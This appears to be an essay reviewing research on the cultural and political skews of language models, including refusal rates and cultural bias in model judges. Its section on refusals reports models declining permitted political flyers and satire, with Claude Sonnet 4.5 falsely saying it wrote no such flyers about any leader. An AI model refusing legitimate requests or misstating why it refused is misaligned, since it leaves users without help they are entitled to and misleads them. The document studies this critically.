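The United States may not be every model's default. Arif and colleagues found that naming a country improved a model's advice more when it moved the model's internal state further, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, which fits an American default. But *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) added a sentence about the user's country to a conversation and counted how often the answer to a subjective question changed. Naming the United States caused the most changes in Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B, and it did not cause the fewest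 in any model. The estimates for single countries are imprecise, and a changed answer may reflect a strong stereotype of Americans instead of a distant default. Still, a model can default to the United States for practical details such as emergency numbers without doing so for tastes.

### Who supplies the norms?

The people who rate answers are an obvious possible source of the skew. OpenAI described its early raters as mostly young and college-educated, which fits the lean towards graduates. But in several widely used public datasets, another model supplied the judgements or the answers. An AI gave the feedback in UltraFeedback. WildChat contains people's real conversations with a chatbot, so GPT-3.5 wrote the answers that later models learn to imitate.

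The choice between such collections can matter more than the choice of base model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of model-generated task instructions. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

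Preference training changed models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard collections mostly express the same values, so the usual explanation, that preference training rewards the raters' values, mostly doesn't apply to them. If both answers support immigration and the chosen one is clearer, a reward model trained on the pair learns to reward clarity. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference training could change a model's stance considerably.

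They call the effect of ordinary preference data minimal, but that understates it. With UltraFeedback, one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 0.27, more than the change Alpaca produced on immigration. A method that used an explicit reward model raised them by 0.20, and DPO by only 0.01. The experiment does not measure how reward models treat unfamiliar customs. A direct test would give a reward model two equally clear answers that differ only in the custom they follow, such as opening a present at once or setting it aside.

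More representative sources exist, but they are smaller than Dolci Instruct, which has 2.15 million items. PRISM has about 8,000 items, with prompts collected from people in 75 countries, and the Aya Dataset has about 204,000, written by a multilingual community. Sahu and colleagues labelled 50 percent of the PRISM items and 68 percent of the Aya items as cultural.

Developers also write down how their models should behave, but this does not guarantee that the models will comply. Anthropic's early principles about non-American perspectives did not prevent the lean that Durmus and colleagues found. In more recent policies on political opinions, Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed, and xAI, which makes Grok, says it aims to maximise users' control. Both companies' models behaved accordingly in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Claude models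 often declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government, while Grok 4 Fast almost never declined.

### What models refuse to write

A refusal is also a judgement about what is acceptable, and it may reflect different norms from the model's survey answers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole.

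The models refused 14 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. These percentages are averages, and the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
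| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time it was asked, and refused every time for Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. In some refusals it said it could not write such flyers about any political leader, which was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. A model's stated reason is poor evidence of what caused a refusal, and the Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause.

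A simple Western bias does not explain this pattern, because a model with the values of a typical Western democrat should be at least as willing to criticise an absolute monarch as a constitutional one. Chinese influence does not fully explain it either, because American models also refused, and their refusals covered the rulers of Thailand and Saudi Arabia as well as China's.

The models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time, whether the government was permissive or restrictive. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, as expected. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and nearly always mentioned human rights in its reasoning, yet it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. It would have been classed as liberal and democratic in an opinion survey, even though a Chinese dissident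 asking it for help would have found it obstructive.

Caution about harm could produce both results. The models were less likely to answer that there were good reasons to join protests against the restrictive governments, and they often cited legal danger or physical risk. Those warnings are reasonable for someone in Riyadh, but applying the same caution to flyers gives a government more protection the more severely it punishes its critics. Each flyer request mentioned a protest in the country, which may have prompted this caution. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

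Criticising the government is legal and safe in Taiwan, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. Neither caution nor local law explains this gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 may show a similar one, but the Board's Taiwan figures seem to have the wrong labels for several models. The rates it gives for Gemini 3 Flash average 7 percent, although that model refused nothing, and 7 percent is DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate for permissive places. The Taiwan results suggest that models may be avoiding subjects they learned in training to treat as politically sensitive, whatever the local law.

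The study covers only ten places, too few to separate the effect of the laws from that of region or political sensitivity. But the models differ, so the pattern is probably not an inevitable result of the text on the web. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive places, and Gemini 3 Flash, from the same developer, refused none.

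## Do models built outside the West hold different norms?

A jury of models from different countries can balance one model's norms against another's only if those norms differ. Earlier results conflict on whether they do. Liu and colleagues found that China was among the countries that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched worst, but Kan and colleagues found that Chinese models favour harmony while Western models favour autonomy.

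Jurors can also differ from each other without resembling their home countries. A Chinese and an American model could both be far from Chinese opinion and still disagree about many cases. Most studies measure only how far each model is from a country's opinion, so their results can't be applied to juries without some reinterpretation.

### A survey about working life

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave two models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI a questionnaire that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures. Many of its 24 questions are about work, such as how people get on with their bosses and whether an employee may break a company rule for the company's good. The answers produce scores on six dimensions. The score for power distance, or how far people accept unequal power, is

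PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is a group's average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses.

The models answered the survey in English and in Simplified Chinese. In each language, they answered with no country named, as Americans, and as Chinese people, completing the survey 20 times under each of these six conditions. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. They call a total of up to 90 points strong alignment and up to 120 soft alignment.

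Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six conditions, even when the prompt told them in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person. A follow-up, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), compared eight models with six countries and ran the survey 50 times per condition. When the prompt named no country, five models were closest to the United States, including both DeepSeek models, which were also the furthest from China. Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were closest to Iran. Mistral Large, a French model, was more than 120 points from every country in the study, including France.

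With no country named, the models' distances from the United States were:

| Model | Developer's country | *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (English prompts) | *The American Ghost in the Machine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 68.5 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 76.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 86.5 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | not tested | 114.2 |
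| GPT-4 | United States | 191.8 | over 120 |

These distances depend on the constant C. All models in the same study share it, so it cancels out in comparisons between them. It doesn't cancel out in comparisons with a country, because country scores come from Hofstede's own surveys. Luther and Brown set C so that the models' scores would centre on 50, so adding or removing a few models could move all the others closer to the United States or further from it. They also asked how "the average person" feels, to make sure that the models would answer. A model's answers may therefore describe the people who appear most in its training data instead of reflecting a view of its own.

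The problem with C doesn't affect the distances between models, which matter more for a jury. In the first study, GPT-4 and GPT-5 must be at least 115 points apart, because their distances from the United States differ by that much. The distances from the United States for GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models differ by less than 9 points. These three could still be far apart if they depart from American scores in different directions, but the totals don't require it. So two generations of one company's models may disagree more than an American and a Chinese model from the same year.

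Luther and Brown conclude that the models reflect their training data rather than their country of origin. They did not examine the training data, though, and a surplus of American text does not explain why Llama 3.1 was closest to Iran.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found no home advantage either, although they asked only how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The survey data didn't include Poland, so the study used Slovakia instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3's distance from Chinese respondents was 0.436, the largest in the study, while Bielik's was 0.173. Qwen3 tended to answer 7 or 8 even when answering as Chinese people, whose average answer is 2.8.

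The Qwen3 model also had only 4 billion parameters, while the others had 11 and 12 billion, so its size may explain its results more than its origin does. The published results for Gemma are inconsistent. Czolgowski and Iyasele say it answered 7 for nearly everyone, which would put it about 0.47 from the Chinese respondents, but they report a distance of 0.199.

### Differences over politics

Developer origin seems to matter more when the subject is politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, indirectly tested the opinions of 19 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China, Russia and the Arab world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably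 thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They then averaged the ratings of figures who shared a political cause, using 61 labels for these causes.

Western models rated figures associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups relatively favourably. The two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, rated them relatively unfavourably, which was the largest difference between regions. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to leaders of China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union.

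That last comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't separate their effects. The regional averages have a similar problem, since models from different regions supported different languages. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models read the descriptions rather than how they wrote them. Still, the political pattern agrees with Bladon and Bent's finding that post-trained models often side with their developer's home region in conflicts between countries.

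Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was closer to official positions than Alibaba's Qwen. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Alibaba aims at an international market. A jury of American models alone would therefore have some political variety if it included both Gemini and Grok, and adding Baidu's model would increase that variety more than adding Qwen.

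Buyl and colleagues' results are compatible with Luther and Brown's if models share many everyday assumptions but differ on the subjects that matter most to their developers' governments and customers. In that case, a Chinese and an American model acting as jurors would probably disagree about a post praising a Hong Kong activist, but might give similar scores to advice on how to speak to a manager. This is only a hypothesis, since the studies used different methods and mostly different models.

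### Models built for one region

DeepSeek and Alibaba sell worldwide, so they have reasons not to make their models distinctively Chinese. Developers of regional models have an incentive to make theirs distinctively local. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones. When the prompt named no country, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models was.

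Agarwal and colleagues also tested six Indian models on 94 questions from Pew's global surveys where Indian and American answers clearly differ. Three of the models were significantly closer to American than to Indian opinion, and the other three were about equally close to both. For example, 63 percent of Americans and 17 percent of Indians called military rule a "very bad" way to govern. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, gave that answer a probability of 98 percent.

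Sarvam-M is a further-trained version of Mistral 3.1, so comparing the two shows what the Indian training changed. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with the left hand, accuracy fell from 61 percent in Mistral 3.1 to 35 percent in Sarvam-M, which is about the level of guessing. Accuracy on American etiquette rose by 4 points, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the drop. Sarvam-M was also further from India on the cultural map than Mistral 3.1, and its answers to the Pew questions leaned more towards American opinion. The other three Indian models with a known parent in the study changed less on Indian etiquette, and two of them improved by one point.

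The skew also appeared when people used the model. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts, most of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For favourite foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian; they included pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still relied on stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

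*Jais 2* (2026) describes two successors to the Jais model that Buyl and colleagues tested. A university in Abu Dhabi and the companies Inception and Cerebras trained both from scratch so that neither would inherit the tendencies of a Western base model. The larger has 70 billion parameters. The training text included over 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. In post-training, the developers added examples in 17 Arabic dialects and material on poetry, cooking, Islam and dream interpretation.

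The developers then tested the models on these subjects and on translation, summarisation and safety. They report leading results on two general Arabic benchmarks among the open models they compared. Most of these tests measure knowledge or skill. To find out whether the training changed the models' values, the developers would have to compare the models' answers with opinion surveys from Arab countries. In Buyl and colleagues' study, the older Jais model was far from the Western models, which suggests that such training can change more than knowledge, but that study covered only political figures.

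A model built in one non-Western country may also fit another country's norms poorly. Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, had people familiar with Nepal's school curriculum mark models' answers to questions from its science and mathematics textbooks. GPT-4o used examples that suited Nepalese pupils in 98 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95 percent. The two Chinese models did worse. Qwen3 scored 90 percent and Kimi K2 scored 80 percent, and Kimi K2's unsuitable examples included prices in US dollars. Kimi K2 also explained things less clearly than the others, so it may have scored lower partly because it is a weaker model.

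### Why models may converge

Developers in different countries train on much of the same web text, and they need large amounts of it to make a capable model. Even for Jais 2, Arabic made up only a little over a quarter of the training data. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the small amount of local text in regional models cannot outweigh the Western text in pretraining. Krutrim-2, which its Indian developer apparently trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion, so a model can lean that way without being built on a Western model.

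Many regional models are built on Western ones. Two of the Indian models started from Meta's Llama 2 and another from Google's Gemma. India's Sarvam-M and France's Mistral 3.1 are two versions of the same model, so a jury that included both would be less diverse than it appeared. Some developers also save money in post-training by machine-translating English instructions and answers, as the makers of three of the Indian models did. This teaches a model to write in Hindi, but the translated answers keep the assumptions of the English originals.

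Distillation is another possible route, since Liu and colleagues showed that a small model can pick up a larger one's opinions from its answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If the accusation is true, it could help explain why DeepSeek's models resemble American ones on Hofstede's survey, but shared web text could produce the same resemblance. Distillation is also compatible with the political differences, because a developer can train its model on another company's answers about mathematics and manners and still train it to answer differently about Hong Kong.

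### Changing the language of the prompt

Someone who only wants different norms may not need a model from a second developer. The simplest alternative is to ask one model the same question in several languages. This assumes that a model's answers in a language reflect the values of that language's speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this assumption in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. Without naming a country, they asked three Gemma and three OpenAI models to imagine ten random people giving their views on a topic. Another model labelled each imagined view as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share in favour on each topic with survey results from different countries.

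Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion when they answered in Dutch. Three leaned the same way in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Neither training text nor post-training explains all of these results. If a model's values came from the text it had read in each language, Danish and Dutch prompts should have produced Danish and Dutch values, since few people elsewhere speak these languages. If they came from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should have leaned towards the United States in Portuguese too.

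Greater fluency in a language did not reliably bring models closer to local opinion. Among the Gemma models, higher scorers on language tests were closer to local opinion in every language. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more fluent models were further from local opinion. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a weak model benefits from understanding the language better, but that beyond some level other things matter more. With only three models in each family, the trends are uncertain. The models also contradicted themselves more often than human samples did, and consistency predicted the match with local opinion better than fluency did. The best correlations were only around 0.4.

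Language has a stronger effect on answers about governments. In the *Nature* study *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that were not about China. With a model as the judge, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

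The likely cause is text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a pretraining collection, closely matched such text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 government-scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese became more favourable than the original model's in almost 80 percent of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects.

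The study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment with Llama 2. A juror model instructed in Chinese may therefore reflect the views the state publishes rather than those Chinese people hold.

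Buyl and colleagues found that the political differences between prompt languages were generally similar to those between developers' regions, and that language and region together had a larger effect than either alone. But changing the prompt language does not always have the same effect as changing the developer. When members of the *Nature* team compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages.

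### Naming a culture or training for it

Cultural prompting changed the results of Hofstede's survey more than language did. With English prompts and no country named, the six models in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* were on average 225 points from China. Switching to Chinese reduced this to 191, and telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people reduced it to 158. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by only half a point in their distance from the United States. On this survey, adding a sentence to the prompt may well make a jury of models more varied than including a model from a Chinese developer would, although 158 points is still a poor match with China.

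How well cultural prompting works depends on the model and the country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries by 24 percent but moved Llama 3.1 further from five of them. (Luther and Brown give 31 percent for DeepSeek, apparently because they divided by the smaller total.) When told to answer as French people, all eight models, including Mistral Large, were closer to the United States than to France. Someone who set up a jury by giving one model six national roles could therefore, without noticing, get two or three jurors that answer more like Americans than like the people they were meant to represent.

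Fine-tuning a model on a culture's opinions takes more work than prompting it, but not necessarily much more. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five groups of Americans that Bielik had represented worst and trained Bielik on their most common answers to questions unrelated to religion. The training used 1,180 examples and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. On the question about God, Bielik's distance from the five groups fell by 16.8 percent.

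The content of the training examples appears to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier work by Jinnai, in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms written in English did better on Japanese norms than one trained on Western norms written in Japanese. A developer could therefore build a culturally distinct juror without much text in the local language, as long as the examples came from people in that culture.

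Such training can also shift the problem to other groups. After the fine-tuning, the five groups that Bielik represented worst all consisted of older Chinese people, and none of these groups had been among the worst before. An average over all 63 groups could hide that change, so anyone who fine-tunes a juror for one culture should also check its answers for the others.

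## Does the skew change a model's verdicts when it acts as a judge?

A skew in a judge can spread further than a skew in a model's answers, which affects the people who use that model. Developers use judges' scores to train other models and rank them on leaderboards, and platforms use the scores to decide which posts stay online.

The choice of judge makes a large difference in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions with five different judges, all using the same grading criteria. The model scored 0.257 on a medical test before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the choice of judge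 in a test about culture. They gave reward models four answers to each question, only one of which suited the culture concerned. The best reward model chose correctly 76.5 percent of the time, and questions about values were the hardest.

They then used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model. Reward models that were better at picking the suitable answer produced language models that did better on cultural tests. Scores on a general multilingual test of reward models barely predicted these results, so overall quality probably doesn't explain the link.

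In moderation, a judge's verdict can remove a post directly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has handed about half of its human moderation requests to language models and plans to go above 90 percent for some kinds of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and handle cultural nuance better. But Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees say the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replies that its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Both claims could be true, since an average over all posts can hide poor results in less common languages.

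### American and Chinese ratings of the same pictures

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called VOIR DIRE to find out whose standards judges apply. It has 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, in pairs that show the American and mainland Chinese versions of the same thing, such as a festive meal. An image generator made all of them with matched settings, so that better lighting or composition would not favour one side. Each pair has a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5.

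Five American and five Chinese raters scored the pictures. Raters within each pool largely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. Yet the correlation between the two pools' scores was −0.12, so the American scores were almost useless for predicting the Chinese ones. The pools differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points on Chinese food. Both pools recognised which culture each picture came from, so their disagreement was about the pictures' merits.

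All ten raters knew both cultures well, were between 24 and 30 years old, and were recruited through university-affiliated groups. They are a narrow sample of either country's population, though people who knew only one of the cultures might have disagreed even more.

Six models then rated the same pictures, three from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Averaged over ten versions of the prompt, the models' scores differed from the Chinese raters' by 1.03 points and from the American raters' by 1.37 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the survey results, but the two halves of the set differed.

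| Pictures | Average error against American raters | Average error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

### Generous scores or a Chinese lean?

Lee and colleagues attribute these results to two failures. One is what they call a calibration failure. Suppose American raters give the boxed lunch a 1 and Chinese raters give it a 4. A judge that never scores below 3 can only give it a 3, 4 or 5, all of which are closer to 4 than to 1. The judge will therefore seem to share the Chinese view, however it evaluates the lunch.

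Now suppose the judge readily gives 1s and 2s to other pictures but still gives this lunch a 4. A reluctance to use low scores can't explain the 4, so the judge must be applying something like the Chinese raters' standard. Lee and colleagues call this an orientation failure.

The evidence for a calibration failure is strong. Depending on the model, only 6 to 16 percent of ratings were 1s or 2s, and only 10 to 24 percent were that low even for the 213 pictures that Americans had scored 2 or lower. The models matched a pool's scores more closely the more generous that pool was than the other.

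The direction of the lean therefore depends on which pictures are in the set. Lee and colleagues looked for pictures on which the cultures might disagree and dropped others, such as one of a cup of instant noodles that both pools rated about the same. Americans rated most of the remaining disputed pictures more harshly than Chinese raters did. If the set had mainly shown dishes that Americans liked and Chinese raters disliked, the same generous judges would have matched the Americans better.

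In a small check on 30 pairs of real photographs, the direction of the skew depended on whether the items were Chinese or American. The judges were 0.18 points closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese items and 0.39 points closer to the American raters on American items. Overall, they matched the Americans slightly better.

The evidence for an orientation failure is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges' lean disappeared when they were told to answer as Americans, an instruction that made them somewhat more willing to give low scores. They measured the lean on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to 1 (the American raters' view). For Chinese pictures, the judges averaged −0.35 over all ten prompts and −0.20 when answering as Americans, so they still leaned towards the Chinese raters.

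But playing an American only partly corrected the judges' use of the scale. Even with the most effective version of the prompt, the judges gave low scores only 22 to 27 percent of the time to pictures that Americans had scored 2 or lower. This shortage of low scores could explain much or all of the remaining lean. A cleaner test would use the 39 pictures that both pools scored low. If a judge gave those pictures low scores but still scored disputed Chinese dishes generously, a general tendency to avoid low scores could not explain the generosity.

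A more favourable interpretation is that the judge may have rated each picture by the standards of the culture it depicts. Each pool gave higher scores to pictures from its own culture, the Americans by 2.20 points and the Chinese by 0.85, so a judge that did this would also tend to agree with the more generous pool. This would be reasonable, since the neutral prompts did not say whose standards to use.

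### The effect of developers, roles and examples

The developer's country made little difference. On Chinese pictures, the American models' scores differed from Chinese raters' scores by 1.00 points and from American raters' by 1.74. For the Chinese models, the differences were 0.88 and 1.92 points. With picture and prompt held constant, the American models leaned towards Chinese raters by about 0.10 points less than the Chinese models did. This gap was not significant when Lee and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, and with only three models from each country, it may also reflect the particular models tested. Mixing American and Chinese models in a jury would probably add little variety on these pictures.

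The role named in the prompt had a larger effect than the prompt's language or the amount of detail about the role, which hardly mattered. The judges' average error was 0.81 when the role matched the picture's culture and 1.09 when it did not. But only Llama 4 Scout moved to the American side on Chinese pictures when told to answer as an American. The best combination of model, role and language was still 1.26 points from the American raters on Chinese pictures, compared with 0.59 on American ones.

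Showing the judges human ratings made the lean slightly worse. Lee and colleagues added five example pictures to the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5, with ratings from either the American or the Chinese pool. Two of the five examples had low scores, but the judges gave no more low scores than before. They gave more 5s, and their position on Chinese pictures moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were almost the same whichever pool the ratings came from. Adding a few local ratings to adapt a judge to a country may therefore only make it give higher scores.

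### Errors that local readers notice

Cultures also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour by an AI. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether short scenes showed an AI doing things such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. Majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions some countries gave opposite answers. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were the strictest about stereotypes.

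Some of these differences may be accidental, because there were only five raters per country and a model had adapted the scenes to each country. Four model judges agreed most with the local majority in places where local raters agreed with each other, such as Nigeria. Disagreement within a culture may therefore partly explain what looks like a judge's misunderstanding of it.

Some cultural errors are less a matter of taste, such as setting a scene in Bangladesh in a coffee shop when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges notice errors like this in 1,050 long answers, including stories, creative ideas and practical advice. The answers are about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and are in English and the local languages. Two native speakers and two models marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers kept an error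 only if all the people who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, some of them in language rather than culture.

Researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of them, and 46 percent of the passages it marked matched an error, for an F1 score of 0.51. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had spotted themselves.

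Judges were better at finding factual errors about a culture than at finding missing context. The six best found 38 to 69 percent of the factual errors, but only 19 to 31 percent of the answers that left out essential cultural context. A judge that misses such omissions will give high scores to answers that seem wrong to local readers.

People miss errors too. They marked an average of 2.26 per answer, whereas the finished dataset has about seven, so models found many of the errors that people later confirmed. Models and people seem to notice different things. The types of error also vary between countries, so *JuICE* cannot show whether judges understand American culture better than the other countries' cultures.

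Explaining the types of error to a judge helped a little. With definitions and examples, Gemma 4 found 39 percent of the errors instead of 34 percent, but it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Examples limited to factual and grammatical errors made the model worse at finding most of the subtler cultural ones.

### The same answer in another language

A judge should give a good translation the same verdict as the original, so researchers can use translations to test its consistency without deciding whose taste is right. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) took 419 pairs of English answers in which one followed the user's instructions better. A model translated them into Chinese and into a mix of Chinese and English, and was told to keep any mistakes. Four judges then compared the answers in each version. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of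 their preferences changed with the language, and all four judges were most accurate in English.

The changes were mostly for the worse. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the better answer 77.9 percent of the time in English and 71.7 percent in Chinese. In all, 14.1 percent of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so about 10 percent must have gone from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right. Faulty translations may explain some of this, but leaving out 19 suspicious items only reduced the range of changed preferences to 9.1 to 13.8 percent.

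Although the judges were less accurate in Chinese, they did not prefer English when Yin showed them the better answer in English beside its Chinese translation. They called 82 to 98 percent of these comparisons a tie, and in the rest they chose Chinese more often than English. The difference was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the Chinese version 15.0 percent of the time and the English version 2.6 percent.

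Judges may still favour English when one answer is right and the other wrong. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exam questions with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, the models were usually more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which means they leaned towards English answers. When the question was in the other language, only some models still favoured English.

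The two results may differ because Yin's judges could declare a tie, while these models had to pick one answer. A model that can't identify the right answer may pick the one in the language it handles best. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between English and other languages was also wider in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. The wider gap could reflect the cultural content of those subjects, but they also depend more on wording.

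A third pattern appears when judges score one answer at a time. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), four judges and four reward models scored the same answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions received some of the highest scores, while English, French and Italian ones received some of the lowest. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale. Reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

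One explanation is that models are more lenient when unsure. Scores rose with the models' uncertainty, but this did not explain the whole difference. The direction of the difference is also unsettled, because *Fairness or Fluency?* cites earlier studies in which answers in less common languages received lower scores.

Developers usually check a judge by how often it picks the better of two answers, but this check can't detect whether the judge scores all answers in one language higher. If a judge adds half a point to every Ukrainian answer, the better Ukrainian answer still wins, but more Ukrainian answers will reach a fixed pass mark. One reward model picked the better answer in 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs, but with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. An answer that accepted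 the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" failed in English but passed in Ukrainian.

### Safety scores in English and Farsi

Leniency in one language can be dangerous when a judge checks whether advice is safe. Telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy, for example, may look harmless but could expose them to arrest. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three guardrails, which are programs that check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. They asked three chatbots 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of migration, also scored the answers.

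The table compares these human scores with scores from FlowJudge, a guardrail that used the English version of the policy. The scale runs from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe).

| Chatbot | Human, English answers | Human, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

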